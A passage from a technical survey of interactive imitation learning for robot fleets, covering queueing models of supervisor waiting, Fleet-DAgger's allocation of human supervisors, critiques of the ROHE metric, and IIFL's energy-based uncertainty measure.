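Nothing went wrong during those seconds because a simulated arm can freeze at any point, unlike a moving vehicle or a gripper that is already losing hold of an object. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, mention underwater vehicles that have to surface to communicate and may be in serious danger while they wait there. They note that engineers can give most vehicles a contingency plan for when nobody responds, but they expect missions to suffer if waits are unexpectedly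 long. For robots like these, the number of idle steps measures the lost work but not the danger, which depends on the robot's state while it waits. A few long waits may do more harm than many short ones.

### The machine-repair model

Factories face the same problem when one mechanic looks after several machines. Each machine runs until it breaks down, waits if the mechanic is busy, and runs again after the repair. The standard model for this is a *finite-source queue*, so called because only a fixed number of machines can send requests. *Finite-Source Queueing Systems and their Applications* (Sztrik, 2001) lists machine repair and machine interference among the model's other names.

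Because the number of robots is fixed, their queue cannot grow without limit. A waiting robot makes no new requests, so as the queue gets longer, fewer robots are left to ask for help. At a helpline that serves a very large population, by contrast, people keep calling at the same rate however long the queue is, and the queue grows without limit if calls arrive faster than the staff can answer them. The drawback for the robots is that they do no work while they wait.

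Let N be the number of robots, A the average number of steps a robot works alone before it asks for help, and S the average service time. Let r = A/S, and let p_k be the share of time that exactly k robots are working alone. The derivation below follows *Machine-repairmen problem*, a teaching text on production systems, with robots in place of machines.

1. When k − 1 robots are working, the supervisor is helping one of the others and finishes at a rate of 1/S per step, which raises the number of working robots to k. When k robots are working, each asks for help at a rate of 1/A, so the number falls back to k − 1 at a rate of k/A. In the long run, the two changes happen equally often:

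   p_(k−1) · 1/S = p_k · k/A.

2. Applying this repeatedly, starting from k = 1, gives

   p_k = p_0 · r^k / k!,

   where p_0 has the value that makes all the shares add up to 1.

3. The supervisor is free only when all N robots are working. Utilisation, the share of time in which the supervisor is busy, is therefore

   ρ = 1 − p_N.

4. The supervisor completes ρ/S interventions per step, and each one is followed by A steps of autonomous work on average. The average number of robots working alone is therefore ρA/S, or ρr.

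5. On average, ρ robots are getting help. The remaining robots are in the queue, so the average number waiting is

   N − ρ − ρr.

6. The average wait per request is this number divided by ρ/S, the number of requests per step. This follows from Little's law, which states that the average number in a queue equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time spent there.

In the user study, a robot under ThriftyDAgger worked alone for about 100 steps per request and then received about 23 steps of help. The ratio r of steps alone to steps with help is 793.2/179.4 = 4.42. For k = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the values of r^k/k! are 1, 4.42, 9.77 and 14.41, which add up to 29.60. All three robots should therefore be working alone for 14.41/29.60 = 49 per cent of the time, and the supervisor should be busy for the other 51 per cent. The average number of robots working alone is 0.513 × 4.42 = 2.27, which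 leaves 3 − 0.51 − 2.27 = 0.22 robots waiting. Over 350 timesteps, that is 76 waiting steps, compared with 77 in the study.

The figures below come from applying the same calculation to all three methods. Hoque and colleagues did not model the queue, so the predictions are calculated from their averages.

| Method | Steps alone per request | Steps of help per request | Utilisation, predicted | Utilisation, observed | Waiting steps, predicted | Waiting steps, observed |
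|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 100 | 23 | 51% | 51% | 76 | 77 |
| LazyDAgger | 72 | 22 | 62% | 63% | 119 | 111 |
| SafeDAgger | 32 | 11 | 65% | 67% | 135 | 115 |

The agreement is weaker evidence for the model than the two pairs of columns suggest, because each row is only one test. The ratio r comes from the same data as the observations, and once r is fixed, utilisation determines the number of waiting steps.

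The model also assumes that autonomy and service times follow an exponential distribution, in which many times are short and a few are very long. Under this assumption, a robot is as likely to ask for help just after an intervention as 90 steps later. This isn't true of an arm that tends to need help at the grasp or at the threading. But the shares p_k are the same for any distribution of autonomy times with the same average, as *Machine-repairmen problem* points out.

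Waiting depends on how much interventions vary in length. If every intervention under a given method lasted equally long, the predicted waiting would fall to 47 steps for ThriftyDAgger, 80 for LazyDAgger and 93 for SafeDAgger. ThriftyDAgger's observed value is one step above the prediction for exponentially distributed lengths, and the other observed values lie between the two predictions. Very long interventions hold up other robots, so less variation in length would shorten the queue even if the supervisor did the same amount of steering. The runs also started with an empty queue, so the observed waits should be slightly shorter than the long-run average.

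### Adding more robots

The model can give a rough estimate of what would happen if the same person served more of ThriftyDAgger's robots. The next table is again a calculation, not an experiment, and uses the values of A and S from the user study.

| Robots | Utilisation | Working alone | Waiting | Share of fleet time spent waiting | Average wait, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 2.3 | 0.2 | 7% | 10 |
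| 4 | 65% | 2.9 | 0.5 | 12% | 17 |
| 5 | 76% | 3.4 | 0.9 | 17% | 26 |
| 7 | 91% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 29% | 51 |
| 10 | 99% | 4.4 | 4.6 | 46% | 106 |

With ten robots, the average wait is about three and a half minutes at the participants' pace, and nearly half the fleet is standing still. Adding a fourth robot raises the average number working alone by 0.6, while adding a tenth raises it by only 0.05.

On average, no more than about 4.4 robots can work alone at once, however many the owner buys. The supervisor can complete at most one intervention every S steps, and each intervention gives A steps of autonomous work, so the limit is A/S = r. It is 3.3 for LazyDAgger and 3.0 for SafeDAgger. Doubling the time between requests or halving the length of interventions would double the limit. If r stays the same, halving the length of interventions halves the average wait per request, because each robot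 ahead in the queue takes half as long to serve.

These figures assume that the policy stays the same and that the person works as quickly with ten robots as with three. A policy that learns from interventions should need less help over time, which would raise the limit. But a busier supervisor may slow down. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70 per cent of the time performed significantly worse. In the table, the supervisor passes that level between four and five robots. Measured in seconds, participants in the user study were already steering 58 per cent of the time with ThriftyDAgger and 73 per cent with SafeDAgger, because steps with a person in control took longer.

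The model also treats requests as independent. When a shared cause such as new lighting makes several robots ask at once, the queue will be longer than the model predicts. The total number of requests over a long period might be no higher, but the supervisor would have quiet stretches and then more work than one person can do.

The estimates may also be too optimistic because the simulator paused between key presses, so the other two robots stood still while the person was thinking. Physical robots would keep working and might run into new trouble. Suppose a robot takes one second per action when it works alone, and a person takes two. The 100 steps of autonomy then last 100 seconds and the 23 steps of help last about 46, so r is 2.2 instead of 4.4, and half as many robots can be working at once.

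### Fan-out and the other kinds of waiting

Researchers who study remotely operated vehicles estimate how many one person can control with a measure called *fan-out*:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

*Neglect time* is how long the operator can ignore a vehicle before its performance becomes unacceptable, and *interaction time* is how long the operator takes to bring it back to an acceptable level. For a robot that asks for help, these correspond to A and S. ThriftyDAgger's fan-out is therefore r + 1, or about 5.4.

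Sztrik calls the same formula the saturation number and explains why it is an upper limit. If every robot worked alone for exactly 100 steps and then needed exactly 23 steps of help, a supervisor could schedule five robots so that no two needed help at the same time. But real requests come at irregular intervals. In the queue model, five robots spend 17 per cent of their time waiting, even though five is below the fan-out.

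Cummings and Mitchell proposed to correct fan-out by adding waiting time to interaction time in the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

They distinguish three kinds of waiting. A vehicle waits during the interaction, while the operator works out a solution and sends it. It waits in the queue while the operator is busy with another vehicle. And it may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help, which they call a loss of situation awareness. The corrected formula counts the first kind as part of interaction time, so it adds only the other two as waiting time.

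Their experiment measured all three kinds of waiting. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. One session had 7 unexpected events that required a new plan, and the other had 13. Participants used one of four displays, ranging from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. On average, the drones waited 82 seconds during interaction, 35 seconds in the queue and 264 seconds for the operator to notice. Waiting for the operator to notice made up 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one.

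One display highlighted future periods of heavy workload and suggested how to avoid them. In the harder session, its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed attention, and long queues formed later. Including waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out in that session by 36 per cent even with the most automated display, and by up to 67 per cent with the others. Only three people used each display, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few.

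The corrected formula also has a weakness, because the waiting time it uses depends on the number of robots, which is what it is supposed to predict. It gives a fan-out of 4.1 with ThriftyDAgger's average wait from the three-robot study, but 3.1 with the wait that the queue model predicts for five robots. Cummings and Mitchell intend the result only as an upper limit. The queue model is more useful for planning a fleet because it calculates the wait separately for each number of robots.

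Hoque and colleagues' idle time measures only one of the three kinds of waiting, the time a robot spends in the queue. They recorded interaction time both as human actions and as seconds spent steering, but neither measure shows how long participants needed to understand a robot's situation before they could help. Cummings and Mitchell count this time as part of the interaction and could not separate it out in their own data either. In the user study, the simulator also paused while participants worked out the situation, so this time did not add to the other robots' idle steps.

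Reorientation could have a large effect outside a simulator. Suppose each request took an extra 10 steps, about 20 seconds, before help began. In the queue model, the share of time that three robots spend waiting would then rise from 7 to 12 per cent under ThriftyDAgger and from 13 to 27 per cent under SafeDAgger. The rise is larger under SafeDAgger because its robots ask for help almost three times as often.

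The chime was meant to eliminate the third kind of waiting, since nobody had to notice that a robot needed help. This is perhaps the strongest argument for robot gating, given how much time Cummings and Mitchell's operators lost by failing to notice. But the chime helps only when the gate detects the problem. A robot that is stuck but doesn't ask for help is counted as working alone, so the time it wastes is recorded under robot actions instead of idle time. HG-DAgger's robots also kept moving while the participant was looking at another screen, and the study did not measure how long they needed help before they got it.

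### Several supervisors with one queue

A fleet that has reached the limit for one person needs more supervisors, and how they divide the work matters. *Machine-repairmen problem* gives an example with 60 machines and ten repairers. Each machine runs on average four times as long as a repair takes, which is close to ThriftyDAgger's ratio of 4.4. If each repairer looks after a separate group of six machines, an average of 35.3 machines run at a time. If all ten repairers share all 60 machines, the average rises to 39.7, just below the limit of 40. Quite small pools provide most of the gain. Pairs of repairers with twelve machines per pair keep 37.4 of the 60 running, and groups of five with thirty machines per group keep 39.1.

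Sharing helps because a repairer whose own six machines are all running can fix machines waiting elsewhere instead of sitting idle. Robot supervisors could gain in the same way if each could take control of any robot at short notice. A shared queue also needs a rule for choosing the next robot, such as first-in-first-out. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (Raeissi and Farinelli, 2018), robots can even decide not to join the queue.

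## Fleet-DAgger: sharing ten supervisors among a hundred robots

When several supervisors can each take control of any robot, the system needs a rule for who helps which robot next. In the three-robot study, robots got help in the order their requests arrived. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, replaced this queue with a program that ranks the robots again at every timestep, and tested it on a hundred simulated robots with ten simulated supervisors. They call the setting, in which several supervisors share a fleet of robots, *interactive fleet learning*.

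Companies such as Waymo, Zoox and Amazon already employed remote staff to take over when robots have difficulty. Most earlier research on assigning such staff assumed the robots' policies stay fixed. In interactive fleet learning, all the robots run the same policy and learn from every correction, so choosing which robot to help affects how often the whole fleet needs help later.

### The fleet as a single problem

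A fleet has N robots and a much smaller number of supervisors, M. The robots do the same kind of task in separate workspaces and don't cooperate. Some states are *constraint violations*, where the robot can make no further progress, such as when it is stuck at the side of a road or has damaged hardware. Only a person can fix this, with a *hard reset* that takes t_R timesteps and returns the robot to a starting state. Supervisors reset the failed robots they are assigned to and steer the working ones.

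The *allocation policy* is the rule that assigns supervisors to robots. At each timestep t it produces a table α with N rows and M columns, in which α_ij is 1 if supervisor j is helping robot i and 0 otherwise. The table has to satisfy two conditions:

Σ_j α_ij ≤ 1 for every robot i,

Σ_i α_ij ≤ 1 for every supervisor j.

Each robot is paired with at most one supervisor at a time, and vice versa. With a hundred robots and ten supervisors, the table has 1,000 entries, at most ten of which can be 1. The allocation policy fills in the table using the states of all the robots, the current robot policy, the previous table, and the type and duration of each intervention in progress.

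Hoque and colleagues look for the allocation policy with the highest expected *return on human effort* (ROHE):

ROHE = (M/N) · R / (1 + H).

R is the total reward of all robots over the whole run, and H is the total time that supervisors spend helping, including resets. The 1 prevents division by zero. In the experiments, the reward is 1 for each completed task, and H is in hundreds of timesteps. If a hundred robots complete 1,000 tasks while ten supervisors help for a total of 20,000 timesteps, ROHE is 0.1 × 1,000/201, or about 0.5.

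### From priorities to assignments

Fleet-DAgger is a family of allocation policies that differ only in their *priority function*, which assigns each robot a non-negative number based on its state and the current policy.

1. The program calculates the priority of every robot.
2. A supervisor in the middle of a hard reset stays until t_R steps have passed. A supervisor who is steering stays for at least t_T steps, the minimum intervention time.
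3. All other supervisors are free. The program lists the robots that have a priority above zero and no supervisor committed to them, with the highest priority first.
4. It assigns the free supervisors to the robots at the top of the list. A robot whose minimum time has just ended may still be among them, in which case its help continues.
5. A robot with a priority of zero gets no help, even if a supervisor has nothing to do.
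6. Every steered step adds a state and the supervisor's action to a shared dataset, and the learning algorithm updates the policy of the whole fleet. Resets add no training data.

Suppose one supervisor is three steps into a five-step reset and another has just finished the minimum time with robot B. B's priority has dropped to 0.3, and robot C, which is working alone, has a priority of 0.6. The first supervisor finishes the reset, the second moves to C, and B continues on its own.

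The minimum time keeps supervisors from switching robots at every step, the problem LazyDAgger's two thresholds were meant to solve. Unlike a first-in-first-out queue, the ranking does not depend on how long a robot has needed help, so a robot in the middle of the list can wait indefinitely if others keep appearing above it.

### C.U.R. and its opening period

Any score can serve as a priority, so Hoque and colleagues turned older gates for single robots into allocation policies and compared them with a new policy, C.U.R. (constraint, uncertainty, risk).

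| Allocation policy | Who gets help |
|---|---|
| Constraint | Failed robots only; supervisors never steer, so the policy does not improve |
| Random | Robots drawn at random, up to a set average amount of help |
| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | Uncertain robots first, then failed ones |
| Fleet-ThriftyDAgger | Robots with a high combined score for uncertainty and chance of missing the goal, then failed ones |
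| C.U.R. | Failed robots first, then uncertain ones, then those at risk of failing |

Uncertainty in C.U.R. is the same quantity as ThriftyDAgger's novelty. Risk is the probability of violating a constraint, whereas in ThriftyDAgger it is the probability of missing the goal. C.U.R.'s definition therefore also works for a walking robot that has no goal to reach. Both scores count as zero below a threshold, which is 0.5 for risk.

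The risk estimate needs examples of failure before the fleet starts. Hoque and colleagues collected them by letting a behaviour-cloned policy run for nearly 20,000 steps in each environment. A two-legged robot failed 376 times, a four-legged one 63 times and a robot hand 47 times. Because failures were rare, the researchers raised their share of each training batch up to a quarter. Collecting failures on physical robots would raise the same problem as it does for ThriftyDAgger.

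At the start of a run, C.U.R. gives failed robots a priority of zero. They stay where they are so that supervisors can spend their time steering. The opening period lasted 1,000 of the 10,000 steps for the two-legged robot, 250 for the four-legged one and 2,500 for the hand.

A later test of a policy that had learned only from demonstrations shows why. A hundred two-legged robots using the policy fell 11,925 times in 10,000 time steps. At five time steps per reset, the resets took almost 60 per cent of ten supervisors' time and taught the policy nothing. A fleet that starts with such a policy and helps failed robots first would use about six of its ten supervisors to stand up robots that would then fall again.

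The drawback is that fewer robots are left working. If 90 of the robot hands dropped their cubes early in the opening period, they would lose up to 225,000 robot-steps, more than a fifth of the fleet's time in the whole run. The method also assumes that a failed robot can stay where it is without harm, which may be true of a hand that has dropped its cube but not of a car stopped in traffic.

### What happens to a robot that gets no help

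In the three-robot study, a robot stood still from the moment it asked for help. In Fleet-DAgger, an uncertain robot that gets no supervisor keeps following its own policy and stops only if it fails. If it recovers first, it drops off the list.

Hoque and colleagues therefore count as *idle time* only the steps a robot spends in a failed state, including the reset. If supervisors are too busy to help uncertain robots, those robots fail more often, but the time they spend working without help isn't counted as idle.

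The machine-repair model does not fit this kind of waiting either, because in that model a robot in the queue needs the same amount of help however long it waits. Here, a robot that at first needed only a few steps of steering can need a reset by the time a supervisor reaches it.

How much this matters depends on how serious a failure is. Failures were minor in the simulations, where a reset took only five steps, as long as the shortest period of steering. If one in ten uncertain robots would fail when left alone, steering all ten would take at least 50 supervisor steps, while resetting the one that fails would take five. Letting the robots fail would therefore save effort, though it would forgo the training data that steering provides. The simulations are a poor model of machines that break when they fall. When Hoque and colleagues varied the reset time between 1 and 500 steps, ROHE and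 completed tasks fell as resets became longer. The number of resets also fell, probably because robots that spend longer out of action have less time to fail again.

### A hundred simulated robots

The main experiment used three environments from a benchmark that the researchers released with the paper:

- Humanoid, in which a two-legged robot has to walk without falling
- Anymal, in which a four-legged robot has to walk without landing on its torso or knees
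- AllegroHand, in which a four-fingered hand has to turn a cube to a given position without dropping it

Ten programs, fully trained by reinforcement learning, acted as the supervisors. The fleet's first policy was trained on 5,000 demonstrated actions. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, and each intervention lasted at least five. The results are averages over three runs.

Hoque and colleagues tried to give every method a similar amount of supervision. They set the Random policy's threshold so that its expected human time matched the average under C.U.R., and they gave the Constraint policy additional demonstrations that took the same amount of time. They tested Fleet-ThriftyDAgger only on AllegroHand, the one environment with a goal state.

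C.U.R. completed more tasks than the other methods throughout the run in all three environments, and had a higher ROHE. It also needed fewer resets on Humanoid and Anymal. On AllegroHand it needed more resets, and its lead in ROHE was smaller. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the task was too hard to learn in the time available, so resetting a hand promptly only gave it another chance to drop its cube.

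Further runs tested C.U.R. without its opening period, first with all three priorities and then with only some of them. The full version had the highest ROHE and completed the most tasks, except that on AllegroHand a version using uncertainty alone had a higher ROHE early on. The versions with fewer priorities are best compared with the three-priority version that also lacked the opening period.

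In the abstract, Hoque and colleagues claim that C.U.R. can reach up to 8.8 times the ROHE of the baselines. They do not name the environment or the baseline, and the figure doesn't appear again in the paper. One of the baselines never learns from its supervisors, so a large ratio is not surprising, and it doesn't show how much C.U.R. outperformed the strongest baseline.

### One supervisor, and longer interventions

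With one supervisor instead of ten, robots failed faster than the supervisor could reset them, and both resets and idle time were very high. The machine-repair model does apply to this part of the problem, because failed robots stand still until the supervisor resets them. On Humanoid, the policy trained only on demonstrations ran for about 79 steps between falls. Each reset takes five steps, so one supervisor can keep at most 79/5, or about 16, of the hundred robots walking.

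The same supervisor could have looked after the fleet once it was trained. The policy that C.U.R. produced with ten supervisors needed only 289 resets in a further 10,000 steps, which would occupy one person for 14 per cent of the time. One supervisor could not have trained the fleet, however, because C.U.R. puts resets first after the opening 1,000 steps, which would leave no time for steering. During those 1,000 steps, one supervisor can demonstrate at most 1,000 actions, compared with 10,000 for a team of ten. An owner who expects to run a fleet with few people may therefore still need many at the beginning.

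Adding supervisors had diminishing returns. On Humanoid and Anymal, the robots completed more tasks as the number of supervisors grew, but they did almost equally well with 25 and 50. On AllegroHand, there was little visible difference between 5 and 50 supervisors.

Hoque and colleagues also varied the minimum intervention time. ROHE fell when they reduced it from five steps to one, because supervisors left too early, and when they raised it to 20 or more, because supervisors stayed after the robot no longer needed them. At very long minimum times, robots stood idle while supervisors were busy with others, and the fleet completed fewer tasks. With a minimum of 500 steps, ten supervisors can begin at most about 200 interventions in a run, compared with 20,000 when the minimum is five.

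Long interventions may also be worse training data. The longer a supervisor steers, the closer the recording comes to an ordinary demonstration, with more states that the supervisor's actions led to and fewer where the robot gets into trouble.

The best minimum is five steps, assuming that supervisors can switch between robots instantly. It would probably be longer for human supervisors, who lose time at every switch.

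### Which allocation trained the best policy

The method that completes the most tasks during training may not produce the best policy. Hoque and colleagues tested each trained policy for another 10,000 steps, during which ten supervisors could reset robots but not steer them. The last row shows the results when the supervisor program controlled all hundred robots.

| Training method | Humanoid: successes | Resets | Anymal: successes | Resets | AllegroHand: successes | Resets |
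|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0 | 11,925 | 33 | 1,134 | 70 | 523 |
| Random | 746 | 340 | 207 | 232 | 7,360 | 2,954 |
| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | 618 | 570 | 257 | 109 | 3,032 | 1,765 |
| Fleet-ThriftyDAgger | – | – | – | – | 4,296 | 1,398 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 289 | 257 | 64 | 6,033 | 2,344 |
| Supervisor program | 894 | 115 | 293 | 1 | 21,609 | 1,202 |

On AllegroHand, random allocation produced the best policy, which completed 22 per cent more tasks than C.U.R.'s and more than twice as many as Fleet-EnsembleDAgger's. The gap between random allocation and C.U.R. is about seven standard errors, but the standard errors are uncertain because each method had only three runs. On Humanoid, C.U.R. completed more tasks than random allocation, but by less than one standard error. Random allocation clearly beat Fleet-EnsembleDAgger there, which helps uncertain robots first. C.U.R.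 produced a clearly better policy than random allocation only on Anymal, where Fleet-EnsembleDAgger completed just as many tasks as C.U.R.

Hoque and colleagues conclude that 10,000 steps are too few to learn a task as hard as AllegroHand. That may explain why every policy fell far short of the supervisor program, but not why random allocation did better than C.U.R. in the same number of steps.

One possible explanation is how C.U.R. divides supervisors' time. After the opening period, it gives resetting a hand that has dropped its cube priority over steering. If hands drop cubes often, much of the human time goes into resets, which provide no training data. Random allocation used about the same total human time but gave failed robots no priority, so more of that time may have gone into steering. Its demonstrations would also have covered both ordinary and unusual states. The experiments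 do not separate these effects.

During the training run, C.U.R. had still completed more tasks on AllegroHand than Random. Prompt resets keep more robots working immediately. Steering improves the whole fleet, but the benefit comes later, and ROHE over a single run includes it only if it arrives before the run ends. If the two AllegroHand fleets kept working with their final policies, the one trained by random allocation would complete about 1,300 more tasks per 10,000 steps.

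The number of resets is also hard to interpret by itself. The AllegroHand policy trained only on demonstrations dropped the fewest cubes but completed just 70 tasks, perhaps because the hands mostly held the cubes without turning them far. Random's policy completed 2.5 tasks per dropped cube, C.U.R.'s 2.6 and Fleet-ThriftyDAgger's 3.1.

The idle times in this test include almost no waiting for a supervisor. On Humanoid, C.U.R.'s robots were idle for 1,447 steps and needed 289 resets, which is five steps per reset, the time a reset takes. The same is true of nearly every other result. Only the demonstration-trained policy on Humanoid produced a noticeable queue, and even there the average idle time was 5.2 steps per reset. The ten supervisors had nothing else to do, so help was almost always available at once. The test is therefore a good comparison of policies, but it doesn't measure how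 well each allocation method works when supervisors are scarce.

### Four arms and two people

Hoque and colleagues also tried the methods on physical robots. Four arms each had to push a small cube across a table to a target, choosing one of four pushes at each step. According to Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023), the arms belonged to two robots in laboratories about a kilometre apart, and supervisors in a third place steered them over the internet with a keyboard. If a cube hit the edge of the workspace or moved out of reach, someone had to move it back by hand.

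The first policy learned from 375 examples, which the researchers expanded to 3,750 by altering the images. Each of the four methods had three runs of 250 steps. C.U.R. had the highest ROHE, the most completed tasks, the fewest resets and the least idle time, but by a small margin.

The researchers give two reasons for the small difference. The risk estimate is harder to learn from camera images than from the simulator's exact measurements, and people are less consistent than programs. If two pushes are equally good, a person may choose either, so the policy learns to spread its probability over both. Its uncertainty is then high even though it needs no help.

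The ratio of robots to people may have been a third reason. Two supervisors could help half of the fleet at any moment, so a poor choice of which robot to help did less harm than it would with ten robots per person. The supervisors also already knew the task, because they were the researchers.

Hoque and colleagues list the assumptions that make their model simpler than a real fleet:

- All supervisors act in the same way.
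- All robots have the same states and actions, and they work independently.
- Supervisors understand a robot's situation perfectly and can switch to it without delay.
- Every hard reset takes the same time.
- All robots act in step, with no network delay.

The assumption about supervisors' awareness is the most doubtful, because operators in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment lost the most time by failing to notice that a vehicle needed them. Later researchers have begun to relax some of the other assumptions. *Fleet Supervisor Allocation* (Akcin, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2025) tests its method with unreliable network connections, and *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) includes a benchmark in which supervisors differ in skill and get tired.

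### What a high ROHE means

ROHE makes it possible to compare fleets that use different amounts of help, but a fleet can score well without being useful. Suppose each of a hundred robots completes one task and then stays stuck for the rest of the run, while ten supervisors do nothing. The fleet's ROHE is 0.1 × 100/1, or 10. In the test after training, the best AllegroHand policy completed 7,360 tasks with about 14,800 steps of human time for resets, so its ROHE by the same formula is about 0.05.

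The size of this distortion depends on the unit of time. If H were measured in single steps instead of hundreds, the stuck fleet would still score 10, but the working fleet would score about 0.05. Hoque and colleagues found a milder form of the problem. Early in the AllegroHand experiment, the uncertainty-only version of C.U.R. completed very few tasks but had a high ROHE because it had asked for hardly any help. They describe the ratios at that stage as erratic.

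Even among fleets that all do useful work, one that does much less than another can have a higher ROHE. The Fleet-DAgger paper does not report ROHE for the test after training because nobody steered, but its definition of human time also includes resets. Counting those, Fleet-ThriftyDAgger's AllegroHand policy scores 6.1 with 4,296 completed tasks, C.U.R.'s scores 5.1, and Random's scores 5.0 with 7,360 completed tasks. Whether Random's extra 3,064 tasks justify about 7,800 more steps of human time depends on the value of the tasks, which the formula does not include.

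Oddly, the factor M/N also lets idle supervisors raise ROHE. If an owner with ten supervisors hires ten more who do nothing, M doubles while R and H stay the same, so ROHE doubles even though the owner pays twice the wages. The factor also makes one result on team size puzzling. On Humanoid and Anymal, ten supervisors had the highest ROHE, although larger teams completed more tasks. By the definition, each member of a team of 25 must have been busy for a larger share of the time than each member of a team of ten, even though both teams looked after a hundred robots. Either that happened or the plotted values leave out M/N.

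Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) later used a second form of ROHE, for single robots, in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*. They divided the success rate by 1 + H/T, where H is the number of interventions and T the number of timesteps. Taken literally, this formula penalises help very little, since one intervention in every 200-step attempt gives a denominator of only 1.005.

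Li and colleagues kept the formula but count episodes instead:

ROHE = success rate / (1 + share of episodes with help).

The penalty for needing help is large here. A robot that succeeds in every episode but needs help each time scores 1/2 = 0.5, while one that never asks and fails in 40 per cent of episodes scores 0.6. The success rate in the formula includes episodes that the supervisor rescued, so a user who needs the work done would usually prefer the first robot. The measure also doesn't account for how long help lasts.

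For a robot that succeeds most of the time, this form treats one call for help as almost as bad as one failed episode. Asking in a further 1 per cent of episodes lowers the score by about 1 per cent, so it has to raise the success rate by about the same amount to be worthwhile. Suppose a robot succeeds alone with probability p. A perfect gate asks only in the episodes that would otherwise fail, and the supervisor rescues them all. The score is then

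1 / (1 + (1 − p)) = 1 / (2 − p).

This score is always higher than p, the score for never asking, but the advantage shrinks quickly as the robot improves. At p = 0.2 the scores are 0.56 with the gate and 0.20 without it. At p = 0.75 they are 0.80 and 0.75, and the gate loses its advantage if it also asks for help in more than 11 per cent of the episodes that the robot would have completed alone. At p = 0.9 they are 0.91 and 0.90, and unnecessary requests in just over 1 per cent of those episodes cancel the gain.

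Li and colleagues' real-robot results show the same pattern. They compared three gates on four tasks, with 20 attempts at each stage of training. On two tasks, the robots succeeded alone in 20 to 50 per cent of attempts, and every gate scored higher than never asking would have. On another task, taking a towel and a screwdriver out of a basket, the robots succeeded alone in 70 to 90 per cent of attempts, and never asking would have scored higher than every gate at every stage.

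After the last round of training with Li and colleagues' own method, the robot completed the basket task alone in 18 of 20 attempts. With its gate active, its ROHE was 0.769, which corresponds to 20 successes with requests for help in six attempts. Without a gate, it would have been 0.90. Some of the 20 successes are hypothetical, because nobody carried out the rescues; an annotator instead judged whether a person could still have saved the attempt when the robot asked for help. Even if every rescue had worked, ROHE would be higher for two failures with no requests than for no failures with six requests.

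## Later fleet systems: supervisors who disagree, robots that need the same lesson, and physical deployment

Fleet-DAgger assumes that all supervisors would act alike in the same situation, and it scores each robot separately. Both simplifications can waste supervisors' time. When supervisors have different habits, a robot can appear uncertain even though it needs no help, which may have happened in the block-pushing experiment. Ranking robots by their individual scores can also send ten supervisors to ten robots that are stuck for the same reason. Later systems address these weaknesses, and some run on physical robot arms.

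### Two good routes round an obstacle

Suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle, and half of its demonstrations go above it and half below. A network that outputs a single action tends to learn the average of the two, which leads straight into the obstacle. A policy that can represent both routes avoids this mistake, but it makes ensemble variance a misleading measure of uncertainty. One copy of the policy may choose the upper route and another the lower, so variance is high even though both copies have learned to pass the obstacle.

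Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *IIFL*, developed a fleet method for supervisors who differ in this way. IIFL stands for Implicit Interactive Fleet Learning. Its policy is an *energy-based model*, a network that takes a state s and a possible action a and outputs a number E(s, a), called the energy. The better an action matches what supervisors do in that state, the lower its energy. The energies define a probability for each action,

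π(a | s) = e^(−E(s, a)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training lowers the energy of the supervisor's action relative to alternatives that the program generates. To act, the robot searches for an action with low energy. At a fork, both routes can have low energy while the path into the obstacle has high energy.

To measure uncertainty, IIFL trains two copies of the model on different random resamples of the data and compares their probabilities for all actions, instead of comparing one action from each. The measure is the *Jeffreys divergence*. With a short list of possible actions, it is

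D = Σ (π₁(a) − π₂(a)) · ln(π₁(a) / π₂(a)), summed over the actions.

It is zero if the copies agree completely and grows as they differ. The probabilities below are invented to show how it works.

| Situation | Copy 1: above, below | Copy 2: above, below | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork seen in the demonstrations | 50%, 50% | 60%, 40% | 0.04 |
| Unfamiliar fork | 90%, 10% | 10%, 90% | 3.5 |

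At the familiar fork, the two copies choose opposite routes half the time, so a test that compared their chosen actions would often trigger a needless request for help. The divergence stays close to zero because both copies give the two routes similar probabilities. At the unfamiliar fork, each copy gives one route a high probability that the data don't support, and the divergence is high.

Real actions are continuous, so Z(s) covers infinitely many of them and is very hard to calculate. Datta and colleagues showed that it cancels out:

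D = E₁[E₂(s, a) − E₁(s, a)] + E₂[E₁(s, a) − E₂(s, a)].

The subscripted E in front of each bracket is an average over actions drawn from the copy named in the subscript, and the terms inside are energies. If each copy assigns its preferred route at the unfamiliar fork an energy of 0 and the other route 2.2, each average is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.76, and their sum is 3.5, as in the table. Adding 100 to all of copy 1's energies doesn't change the sum, because one average falls by 100 and the other rises by 100.

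Two copies can still agree by chance in an unfamiliar state. Datta and colleagues measured the correlation between the divergence and the distance from the robot's action to the expert's over 1,000 states. It was 0.69 with two copies and 0.80 with five, but the divergence took 2.6 times as long to compute with five.

### How much the energy-based policy helped

A simple navigation test separated disagreement between demonstrations from compounding errors. A simulated robot had to pass a fork and then follow a corridor where wind pushed it off course. The 100 demonstrations used both branches of the fork and contained no wind. Ordinary behaviour cloning stopped at the fork. An energy-based policy trained only on the demonstrations passed the fork but had not learned to return to the middle of the corridor after the wind pushed it aside. After interactive training, IIFL's robot completed all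 100 attempts alone.

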